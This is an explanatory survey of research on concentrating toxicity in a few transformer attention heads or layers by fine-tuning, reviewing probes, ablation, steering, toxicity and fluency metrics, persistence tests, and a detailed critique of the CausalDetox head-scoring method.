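# Localising a concept in a few model components by fine-tuning, and whether it persists

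## What it means for a concept to sit in a few components

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. What it has learned is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, and ordinarily nobody can identify the weights that hold one concept. Some researchers try to change this by choosing a small part of the network and fine-tuning the model (training it further) until one concept, such as toxic language, affects the output mainly through that part. A developer who succeeds could monitor the concept in one place, weaken its effect while the model generates text, or remove it by deleting the part. However, the concept may also affect the output through other parts of the network, and it may move when somebody trains the model again.

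### Layers, heads, neurons and fine-tuning

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) called the residual stream passes up through the layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately through thousands of neurons, each producing a single number. Heads and MLP blocks take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Because the outputs add up, a head in an early layer can influence a neuron many layers later, and two heads can supply the same information.

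A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can single out, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP neuron, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a trained model). What counts as "a few" depends heavily on the kind of component. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text. It changes the weights but not the architecture, so the same head computes a somewhat different vector from the same input. The experimenter also chooses which weights to update. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for making models less toxic, updates only the projection weights of 18 or 36 selected heads. The rest of the network is frozen but still affects the output. Frozen components keep whatever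 they carried before, and those in layers after an updated head now receive altered input.

### Fixing a concept with texts

Experimenters define a concept such as toxicity by choosing example texts, because a model's components don't come labelled with concepts. One way is to collect one set of texts that express the concept and another set that don't. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used 356 entries from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with toxicity scores above 0.875 and 379 with scores below 0.0275. Such sets can also differ in topic, length and dialect, so a component that separates them may be responding to one of those differences rather than to toxicity.

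Paired texts reduce the problem. The toxic sentence "Only an idiot would believe this report" and its polite paraphrase "I do not find this report convincing" make roughly the same point, so a difference in a head's output between them is more likely to reflect toxicity. Averaging this difference over many pairs gives a direction in the head's output that represents the concept. Wang and colleagues use ParaDetox, a dataset in which each toxic sentence comes with three polite rewrites by human writers, and add pairs generated by the language model Vicuna-13B. They acknowledge that the model's biases may carry over into the synthetic pairs. Even in good pairs, the polite paraphrase also tends to be more formal. Any result about where toxicity sits therefore depends on how the chosen texts differ.

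### Finding a location and making one

Researchers can look for the components that already matter for a concept, without changing the weights, or they can choose the components first and train the model so that the concept runs through them. They often do both. Wang and colleagues rank a model's heads by their estimated influence on toxicity and then fine-tune the top ones to concentrate toxicity there. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, search for the components behind a model's recall of facts and then train only those components to remove the facts.

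Evidence about where a concept sits in the original model is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning has concentrated it in chosen components, and vice versa. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a map of the original model may no longer apply. Training may also build a second copy of the concept in the chosen heads and leave the original working where it was, a failure that cannot happen when an experimenter only looks for an existing location. To show that training concentrated a concept, an experimenter has to measure both inside and outside the chosen components, before and after training.

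### Four tests and their blind spots

The sentence "toxicity sits in this head" bundles together several claims, and each needs its own test.

The usual way to test whether a concept can be read from a component is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the component's activations. Probes take little compute to train, but they often succeed even on components that have little influence on the model's output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, a probe on the full hidden state succeeded at every layer and so did not help locate the concept, although interventions had their largest effect at one particular layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into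 many small features and deleted them in groups. Deleting features that had large weights in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that mattered to both changed up to 27%, and deleting random features changed 1%. Probes can also understate a component's influence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some internal positions influence the count although a probe recovers it from them only weakly.

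Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by setting the component's output to zero, or to an average, and measuring what the model loses. This is a more direct test than a probe, but it is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing ablation code for GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, and found that it zeroed a slice of the attention output after the model had already mixed the heads together. The faulty and corrected procedures gave nearly unrelated rankings (a correlation of 0.057) and shared none of their top five heads. Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, because accuracy cannot fall below 0% and can hide a large loss of confidence when it is near 100%. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for a word-copying task lowered this log-probability by 0.412 nats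 (natural-log units) on fresh examples, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. It remained unclear whether the damage was specific to copying, because the contrast with an arithmetic task weakened in a larger rerun. Some of the damage may also come from the zeroing itself, since the model was never trained with a head outputting exactly zero.

Ablation can also miss a real cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when several pathways are each enough on their own, removing one may change very little. Networks sometimes also compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer led another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many single heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete and usually left a small effect.

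A component is **sufficient** for a behaviour if activating it produces that behaviour. One test is steering, in which the experimenter adds the toxicity direction to a head's output on a harmless prompt and checks whether the model produces toxic text. A stricter test keeps only the chosen components working and checks whether the behaviour survives. Steering can mislead because the residual stream carries an added vector to the later layers whichever head it enters through, so the vector may trigger mechanisms that this head never triggers by itself. Failed steering is also weak evidence, since Macocco and colleagues found that steering which worked on base models barely introduced a concept into instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Wang and colleagues combine necessity and sufficiency into a single number, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which they estimate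 for each head.

It is hardest to establish that no other components carry the concept, since that is a claim about everything outside the chosen set. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this for the distinction between living and lifeless things. It identified the connections that carry the distinction, deleted them, and ran the same search on what remained to look for a backup. The paper notes that even finding none would not rule out a backup that is spread over many connections or that appears only on other data.

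Exclusivity is different from specificity, which is whether a component does anything besides carry the concept. A head could be the only one that carries toxicity and still do other things, so deleting it could damage other abilities. Li and Subramani tested specificity on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. When the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components, or 5.4 points more under a second search method. Sets of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small fraction of those involved in any one example.

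### An invented example

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. On a toxic prompt each adds 1 to the same coordinate of the residual stream, and on a polite prompt each adds 0. A later neuron makes the continuation toxic whenever the total exceeds 0.5. A probe on head A correctly classifies every prompt as toxic or polite.

| Prompt | Intervention | A adds | B adds | Total | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
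| toxic | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | toxic |
| toxic | ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | toxic |
| toxic | ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | polite |
| toxic | steer A by −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | polite |
| polite | set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | toxic |

Head A passes the probe and sufficiency tests, but ablating it changes nothing because B carries the same information. Ablating A would also change nothing, and the probe would still be perfect, if A wrote to a coordinate that no later component uses. Ablating B alone distinguishes the two cases, because it stops the toxicity only if A's coordinate is unused.

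The steering row matters because detoxification experiments often report this kind of result. A strong enough push at A cancels B's contribution as well as A's own. The resulting fall in toxicity shows that A is a usable place to intervene, even though half of the signal was in B.

### Scoring toxicity and fluency

Each of these tests needs a number for "the behaviour". For toxicity, it usually comes from a classifier that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. The most influential classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and lists many faults. The service scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom. In early evaluations it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It flags African-American English too often and misses hatred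 that is only implied. Jigsaw also retrained it without marking the versions, and when researchers later rescored RealToxicityPrompts, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can recompute the old scores. Detoxify, the open classifier that Wang and colleagues use, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

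Such classifiers are better at comparing averages than this list suggests. Macocco and colleagues found that one of them ranked combinations of models and methods almost exactly as a large language model judge did (a rank correlation of 0.96), and that the judge agreed well with human raters. For localisation, however, there is a risk if the scores that define the concept are sensitive to swear words and the names of minorities. Training may then concentrate exactly those cues in the chosen heads, and a test with the same kind of classifier will still indicate success.

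A model that produces gibberish also scores low on toxicity, so experimenters need a second number for the damage done to language ability. The usual one is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. If three tokens received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. As *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a perplexity of k means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. The measure has two uses that are worth keeping apart. Computed by the altered model on ordinary text, it shows how well that model still predicts language. Computed by a fixed outside model on the altered model's output, it shows how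 predictable the output is.

A sharp rise in perplexity after fine-tuning is a warning sign, but a steady value is weak evidence that nothing else broke, because predictable text can still be bad. Across Macocco and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. Some steered models kept repeating one sentence about carrots, which gave very low perplexity, while some fine-tuned models wrote ornate, fluent prose with high perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a standard transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite assigning it very low perplexity.

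### Two kinds of persistence

Suppose the training worked and toxicity now depends on head A alone. Asking whether this lasts can then mean two things, which require different experiments.

A concept's location persists if the model still relies on the same component for that concept after further training. To test this, an experimenter ablates A, records how far toxicity falls, and restores A. The experimenter then trains the whole model on other text without the localising objective and ablates A again. If the model is still capable of toxicity but the second ablation removes much less of it, the concept has spread or moved. A probe on A cannot replace the second ablation, because its accuracy could stay perfect while head B also learns the concept.

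Removal of A persists if A stays absent when the model is trained further. To test this for toxicity, the experimenter confirms that it is gone, trains the model further, and measures whether and how fast it returns. Training on harmless text shows whether toxicity returns without being retrained, and training on toxic text shows how much of it is needed to restore toxicity. Almost any model will learn toxicity from enough toxic text, so the natural comparisons for the second test are a model that never learned toxicity and one that unlearned it without localisation. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test on facts and found that models resisted relearning better when unlearning had targeted the components that look facts up. The robustness of the removal depended heavily on the method used to pick the components.

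Neither kind of persistence implies the other. Toxicity might stay in head A through any amount of ordinary training, but return within a few training steps after A is deleted, because the rest of the network still holds the vocabulary and grammar of insults. A developer who deletes the component straight after the fine-tuning needs only the removal to last, while one who keeps it to measure or control the concept needs the location to last through every later round of training.

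## Where toxicity sits in models not trained to localise it

We can credit a training objective with concentrating toxicity in a few components only if we know how concentrated toxicity is without that training. Researchers studying models of 124 million to 70 billion parameters usually find that some components matter more than others, but they disagree about which ones. In the largest model, deleting the components that looked most toxic had little effect.

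### Early layers or late layers

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared toxic and neutral texts in five models of one to three billion parameters. One of their scores uses activations. For each attention or MLP block in layer $\ell$, they average the block's output over toxic prompts ($\mu_t^\ell$) and over neutral prompts ($\mu_n^\ell$), and add up the absolute differences across all dimensions $i$:

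$$S^\ell = \sum_i \big|\mu_{t,i}^\ell - \mu_{n,i}^\ell\big|$$

By this score, toxicity in Qwen2.5-1.5B shows up mainly in MLP blocks, most strongly in layers 1 to 5 and again near the end. In Phi-2 and Gemma-2-2B, MLP and attention blocks both score high in the early layers. In the later layers, toxicity shows up mainly in the MLP blocks of Phi-2 and the attention blocks of Gemma-2-2B.

The score shares the main weakness of a probe, since a block can respond to toxic text without influencing what the model writes. It also depends on scale, so a block whose outputs are ten times larger than another's gets ten times the score for the same relative difference.

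Their other score uses gradients. For each text they compute the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. They then measure how strongly a small change in a layer's output $h_\ell$ would change that entropy, and subtract the neutral average from the toxic one:

$$s_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{toxic}} \lVert \nabla_{h_\ell} H \rVert - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{neutral}} \lVert \nabla_{h_\ell} H \rVert$$

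In TinyLlama-1.1B the highest-scoring blocks are in layers 0 to 6, and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct they are in layers 19 to 23. These two results can be compared directly because both use the gradient score and the ParaDetox dataset. Neither can be compared directly with the result for Qwen, where the paper's main evidence is the activation score. The gradient score contains no reference to toxic words, so a layer may score highly because the model's confidence is more fragile on slang and insults, whether or not that layer helps to produce them.

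Beniwal and Singh then edited the weights of the top-scoring layers. Let $k$ be the average activation that toxic texts send into a block's output matrix $W$, and $\delta$ the difference between the toxic and neutral averages. The edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta k^\top}{k^\top k},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. An input that resembles $k$ loses $\alpha\delta$ from its output, and an input at right angles to $k$ passes through unchanged. The paper treats neutral text as the second kind of input. That seems doubtful to me as a general assumption for paired paraphrases, which share most of their meaning and many of their words, so their average activations probably resemble $k$ as well.

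Editing MLP blocks lowered the share of outputs that the safety classifier PolyGuard flagged by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing only attention blocks raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. The experiment did not include edits to randomly chosen layers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the scores correctly indicated where to edit or whether editing most MLP blocks would have had the same effect.

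An earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL shows why that comparison matters. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing, which other researchers had developed to locate facts in models. They took 1,298 prompts that look harmless but usually lead the model to a toxic continuation, and picked out the most toxic phrase in each. They ran each prompt once normally and once with random noise added to that phrase. Then they ran it again with the noise but restored the original activation at one point in the network, and measured how much this raised the probability of the toxic continuation. For most prompts, the rise was largest when the restored point was in the first six layers.

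However, early layers are close to where the noise is added, so repairing one gives the rest of the network a nearly clean version of the phrase. A large effect there could mean only that early layers process the prompt. The editing results support some caution. Das and colleagues rewrote MLP weights so that the model would answer such prompts with a stock refusal. Editing several of the traced layers lowered the toxic share of outputs from 62.9% to 53.4%, while editing several random layers lowered it to 28.6%, with almost the same perplexity.

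The random edits had damaged the model. One output kept repeating "provocative prompts", a fragment of the stock refusal, and GPT-3.5 rated the model's text less coherent than text from the model with traced edits (2.73 against 3.29). When the researchers instead trained the edit only to make the toxic continuation less likely, without supplying a replacement, editing random early layers still gave slightly less toxicity than editing traced ones (19.4% against 22.3%, on about 100 prompts). Editing the traced layers gave lower perplexity and slightly better coherence. Tracing therefore helped to find layers where an edit does less damage, but this does not show that toxicity depends on those layers.

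### Heads that write toxic words

The evidence that toxicity is somewhat concentrated is better for attention heads than for layers, which are much larger units. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral-7B whose outputs point towards toxic words. They used the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Each row of this matrix is a direction that represents one token.

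The researchers had another language model, Llama 3.1, extract toxic words from Mistral's own responses, and kept only the rows for those words. For each head, an algorithm then picked the row that best matched the head's outputs across all prompts, found the best fit to the outputs using the rows picked so far, and repeated the search on the remainder. Each head's score was the share of its variance that the toxic rows reproduced after about 50 rounds.

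They inverted the top heads, multiplying each one's output by −1, and counted toxic responses on RealToxicityPrompts and on TET, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they inverted ten random sets of other heads, matched to the top heads in number per layer. In the table, 1 means as many toxic responses as the unaltered model gave, and the values for the random sets are medians.

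| Heads inverted | RealToxicityPrompts, selected | RealToxicityPrompts, random | TET, selected | TET, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Inverting 32 heads, about 3% of the total, halved toxicity on TET. Inverting random sets of other heads in the same layers barely reduced it, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. This comparison makes the result considerably stronger evidence than the layer edits. Toxic words that the researchers had not used to select the heads also became rarer, although inverting eight heads did not have this effect on RealToxicityPrompts.

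Inversion is a stronger intervention than ablation, though, because it subtracts a head's contribution twice instead of once. It can cancel signals from other heads, like the strong push on head A in the invented example. Basile and colleagues therefore found good places to intervene, but their numbers don't measure how much toxicity runs through the selected heads. Even with 32 heads inverted, between half and two thirds of the toxic responses remained.

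Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) did ablate heads in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They trained lenses, which are linear maps that translate a component's output into a prediction of the model's next token. To flag toxic heads, they ran 200 toxic prompts, passed each head's output at the last token through a lens, and counted how many of the 50 most likely words were on a list of toxic words. With the lens the paper recommends, the five highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B accounted for 35% of all toxic words counted. Every lens ranked head 24 in layer 23 first.

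Zeroing the 15 highest-ranked heads lowered the average toxicity of the 8B model's outputs by 16.7%, while zeroing 15 random heads raised it by 4.2%. Perplexity barely changed. This is the most direct evidence that some of the toxicity in an ordinary model of this size depends on a few heads, but it is fragile. Zeroing 15 heads selected with other trained lenses changed toxicity by +0.4% and −0.8%, even though those lenses shared three of their top five heads with the recommended lens. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper attributes differences of a few points to noise.

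Some abilities are far more concentrated than toxicity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41%, and performance on general tasks by 1%. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages did nearly the same damage as zeroing them, so the use of zeros was not the main cause. Accuracy and toxicity are measured on different scales, but no result found for toxicity in an ordinary model shows nearly as much concentration.

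### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B had opposite results on the same score, and there is no obvious reason why separately trained networks should represent a concept at the same depth. But much of the disagreement comes from the methods, which measure different things under the same name.

Causal tracing starts from a phrase in the prompt, so it tends to favour layers that process the phrase early. A lens or a list of toxic words favours components whose output already resembles words, which are usually late in the network. The choice of lens alone can change the result. In Llama-3-8B, the later half of the layers contained 167 times as many toxic words as the earlier half with the recommended lens, but only about twice as many with three others.

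Even if we can reliably identify where toxicity is visible in a model, intervening there may not work best. Pettyjohn and colleagues extended their search from heads to the inputs and outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks, and subtracted a toxicity direction at the places they had flagged. In the 8B model, the outputs of MLP blocks contained the fewest toxic words of any component type, yet changing them reduced toxicity most. It fell by 34%, about three times the reduction from the attention-head method, while perplexity rose by at most 10%. In GPT-2, changing the input to attention blocks worked best, but the same change had almost no effect in the 8B model.

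The prompts differ as well. With ParaDetox, the model reads text that is already toxic, whereas Das and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that look harmless. Basile and colleagues preceded RealToxicityPrompts with an instruction telling Mistral not to say "anything nice". Some of the heads they found may therefore help the model follow a request for rudeness rather than produce it unasked.

The results also depend on what counts as toxic. Beniwal and Singh scored outputs with two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard, whose categories include privacy violations and election misinformation as well as hate. On the unedited Llama-3.2-3B, LlamaGuard flagged 2.2% of outputs and PolyGuard 37.8%. The classifiers also gave conflicting results on whether editing attention blocks helped. Both measured zero toxicity after one very strong edit, but that edit raised perplexity from 22 to 9,297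 and left the model producing nonsense.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested methods that search for the neurons behind a memorised text, and found that even the successful methods picked neurons that were not specific to that text. Toxicity is a much vaguer target than one memorised text, so I expect a component that scores highly for it to do other things too, such as handling informal language, unless an experiment shows otherwise.

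### The 70-billion-parameter model

Pettyjohn and colleagues ran the same head search on GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, so theirs is the best available evidence on model size. The table shows the share of toxic words in the top five heads, as a range across lenses, and the share that five heads would have if every head contributed equally. The last two columns show the change in average toxicity after zeroing 15 heads, a test that the paper reports only for the two Llama models.

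| Model | Heads | Top-five share | Equal share | 15 flagged heads zeroed | 15 random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 29–36% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 16–35% | 0.5% | −16.7% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 3–10% | 0.1% | −4.1% | −0.5% |

In the 70B model, the top five heads account for at most about 10% of the signal, and the researchers conclude that zeroing flagged heads works no better than zeroing random ones. In their view, this is because targeted ablation needs a concentrated signal and the signal in this model is too spread out. They acknowledge that they base this explanation on observation and have not tested it by experiment.

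I find it plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair to the larger model. Fifteen heads are 1.5% of the heads in the 8B model but 0.3% of those in the 70B model, where 1.5% would be 75 heads. Toxicity is also more concentrated at 70B, where the top five heads have about 100 times their equal share with the recommended lens, compared with about 70 times at 8B. Zeroing 75 heads might have worked. However, subtracting a toxicity direction from the attention output of the layers with flagged heads also failed at 70B. It cut toxicity by 1.7% at a low strength and raised it by 3.2% at a higher one, whereas the same strengths cut it by 11.0% and 17.6% at 8B.

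The 70B test also used only 40 prompts, too few to rule out a modest effect. Other heads may have compensated for the loss, or their functions may already have overlapped. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) suggests such an overlap for heads that help distinguish word senses, because ablating them in a 410-million-parameter model had only a small effect.

Three models are also too few to establish a trend. GPT-2 small is a base model, while both Llama models are instruction-tuned, which can suppress toxic output without removing the mechanisms that produce it. Beniwal and Singh conclude that larger models are easier to intervene on, but their largest has only about three billion parameters.

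Still, the 70B result is the main reason to consider training a model to concentrate toxicity. If toxicity in a large model doesn't depend on a few heads, a developer has to either intervene more broadly or train the model so that it does.

The same result is a reason to doubt that success in a small model will carry over to a large one. A method that starts by ranking a model's existing heads, such as Wang and colleagues', has less left to localise when five of them already hold a third of the signal. At 70B, it would have to remove the toxicity signal from thousands of other heads, or at least stop the model from using it.

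## CausalDetox: fine-tuning selected attention heads on a toxicity objective

CausalDetox directly attempts to make a language model carry toxicity in a few chosen attention heads. Wang and colleagues, who published it in April 2026, score every head by an estimate of its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), pick the heads with the highest scores, and then train those heads to score higher. Most of their experiments steer the selected heads without any training. They fine-tuned only one model, LLaMA-3-8B, on one dataset, and the average toxicity of its outputs fell by 8% to 12%. They did not measure whether toxicity depended more on the chosen heads after training than before.

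### Paired texts

Some of the paired toxic and polite texts come from ParaDetox. The rest come from ParaTox, a new dataset the researchers built from 6,514 sentences in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text, and 14,200 in Implicit Hate, a human-curated collection in which the hatred is often implied. They used Vicuna-13B to write one polite and one toxic paraphrase of each sentence, because the two Llama models they tried first frequently refused to write toxic text.

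Vicuna sometimes refused too. It produced a valid toxic paraphrase for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.57% of the Implicit Hate sentences. The researchers attribute the gap to ToxiGen's more explicit content, which is more likely to trigger Vicuna's safety training. If they are right, the pairs underrepresent the most explicit sentences. A paraphrase counted as valid if it was not blank, irrelevant or nonsensical. The filter did not check that the toxic version was toxic, so some pairs may differ less than their labels imply. In the results below, "ToxiGen" and "Implicit Hate" refer to these two parts of ParaTox.

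CausalDetox records the output vector of every head as the model reads both texts of each pair. It scores the heads and computes steering vectors on half of the pairs, tests the result on the other half, and averages over the two folds.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) generalised Judea Pearl's definitions of necessity and sufficiency to find features that explain a label. (This is Yixin Wang, not the Yian Wang of CausalDetox.) In its main example, the label is whether a picture contains a dog. A dog's face is sufficient for the label, because adding one to a picture without a dog would change the label. Grass often appears in pictures of dogs but is not sufficient, because adding grass to a picture does not put a dog in it. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is not necessary, because a picture still shows a dog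 after one leg is erased.

Let $Z$ be the feature and $Y$ the label, and let $Y(Z=z)$ be the label that an example would have if we forced the feature to take the value $z$. The probability of necessity (PN), the probability of sufficiency (PS) and PNS are then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y \mid Z=z,\,Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(Z=z)=y \mid Z\neq z,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z=z)=y \text{ and } Y(Z\neq z)\neq y\big)$$

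For toxicity, PN is the chance that a toxic text with the feature would stop being toxic without it. PS is the chance that a harmless text without the feature would become toxic with it. PNS is the chance that a text would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it.

Nobody can observe PNS directly, because the same text cannot both have a feature and lack it. However, we can calculate a lower bound from experiments:

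$$\mathrm{PNS} \;\geq\; P\big(Y=y \mid do(Z=z)\big) - P\big(Y=y \mid do(Z\neq z)\big),$$

where $do$ means that somebody sets the feature instead of just observing it. Suppose that 70% of texts are toxic when we force the feature on and 20% are toxic when we force it off. Then for at least 50% of texts, the feature makes the difference between toxic and harmless. The bound is exact if the feature never prevents toxicity.

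Wang and colleagues estimate the bound from recorded activations, without intervening on any head. This takes much less computation than switching each head on and off and counting the toxic outputs, but it depends on further assumptions.

### Scoring a head from its activations

All heads process the same text, so their activations are correlated. If the hateful texts in a dataset often mention immigration, a head that responds to that topic will seem to respond to toxicity. To adjust for this, CausalDetox trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and approximately rebuilds the input from it. For each text $i$, a code $c_i$ of 32 numbers stands in for shared context, such as topic and style.

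They then fit a linear model for each head, which predicts the toxicity label (0 or 1) from the head's output $z_i$ and the context code:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z_i + \gamma^\top c_i + \text{error}, \qquad \text{error variance } \sigma^2$$

The coefficients $\beta$ measure how the head's output predicts toxicity once the model also has the context. Write $a_i = \beta^\top(z_i - \bar z)$ for the head's contribution to the prediction for text $i$, relative to its average, and $b_i = \gamma^\top(c_i - \bar c)$ for the context's contribution. The head's score is

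$$S = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^2 + 2a_ib_i\big)$$

The researchers rank all heads by $S$ and keep the top $K$. Scoring takes about 6 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for training a probe on every head. They call this a sevenfold speedup, though the two figures give a factor of 4.5.

In Wang and Jordan's derivation, this expression plus a constant approximates the logarithm of the lower bound for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues leave out the constant. This does not affect the ranking if the constant is the same for every head, but $S$ is then not the logarithm of a probability, because $S$ can be any positive number and such a logarithm is never above zero.

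A more serious difficulty is that the labels describe texts that the model reads. In Wang and Jordan's setting, annotators label a picture by looking at it, so changing the picture can change the label. In CausalDetox, a person or Vicuna wrote each text before the model read it, so a head's activity cannot change the text's label. A head can change what the model writes next, but the formula contains no information about that effect. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), by contrast, learns a gate for each head and classifies the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to its effect on the model's task performance.

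The context adjustment has problems as well. Many heads probably respond to toxicity to some extent, so a code that summarises their activations may include toxicity itself. The formula also raises a head's score when its contribution points in the same direction as the context's. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a text adds 0.5 to the score if the head contributes 1 and the context contributes 0, but it adds 1.5 if both contribute 1. The CausalDetox paper describes the autoencoder's input in one place as the joined activations of all heads and in another as the outputs of a single head. A code computed from one head could not separate what is specific to that head from what it shares with the others.

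Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully identified causes inside the language model. They present PNS as a principled way to select heads and rely on ablation experiments to support it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a head outputs a single number, that $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, and that the context contributes nothing. The head outputs +1 on two toxic texts and −1 on two polite ones. Its score is

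$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1+1+1) = 2$$

If training moves the outputs to +2 and −2, the score becomes

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(4+4+4+4) = 8$$

This could be a real improvement. If the error variance stays at 1, the share of the label's variance that the head explains rises from 50% to 80%. But training could also double the head's output without adding any information about toxicity, and the score would still rise to 8 if $\beta$ stayed at 1. Refitting the linear model to the same labels would then lower $\beta$ to 0.5 and return the score to 2.

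In one version of their method, Wang and Jordan require every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which prevents gains from rescaling. The description of CausalDetox includes no such requirement for fine-tuning, and it does not specify whether the linear model is refitted as the heads change. Part of any rise in the score may therefore come from larger activations.

The example also shows how close the score is to an ordinary probe. If there is no context term and we refit the linear model for each head, the score simplifies to

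$$S = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the head explains. With four texts, an $R^2$ of 0.5 gives 2 and an $R^2$ of 0.8 gives 8, as above. The highest-scoring head would then simply be the one that best predicts the label. Any causal advantage over such a probe has to come from the context adjustment.

### Training the selected heads

For fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues take the top 18 or 36 heads, which is 1.8% or 3.5% of the model's 1,024, and update only their projection weights $\theta$. They maximise

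$$\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{selected heads}} S_h(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta),$$

where $S_h$ is their estimate of log PNS for head $h$. The term $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's next-token probabilities and is meant to preserve fluency. Training runs for five epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

The paper does not give the weight $\lambda$ or the texts used to compute the penalty. Because $S_h$ has no upper limit, how far the heads change depends on the balance between the two terms and on when training stops, and other researchers cannot reproduce that balance without these details. The paper also includes no comparison with training that omits the penalty, so readers cannot tell how much the penalty contributed to the tuned model's fluency.

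The objective also has no term that makes the rest of the network carry less toxicity or makes the output less toxic. Take the earlier invented example, in which heads A and B each add 1 on a toxic prompt and either is enough to make the continuation toxic. Suppose we train A until it adds 3 on toxic prompts and still adds 0 on polite ones. With $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ fixed, A's score rises ninefold. The total on a toxic prompt rises from 2 to 4, so the continuation is still toxic. The output has not changed, so the KL penalty is zero. If we ablate A, B still adds 1 and the continuation is still toxic.

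In this example, training has raised the score without any trade-off, but toxicity is neither weaker nor more dependent on A. A real model might behave differently, for example because its later layers respond to the size of A's output, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

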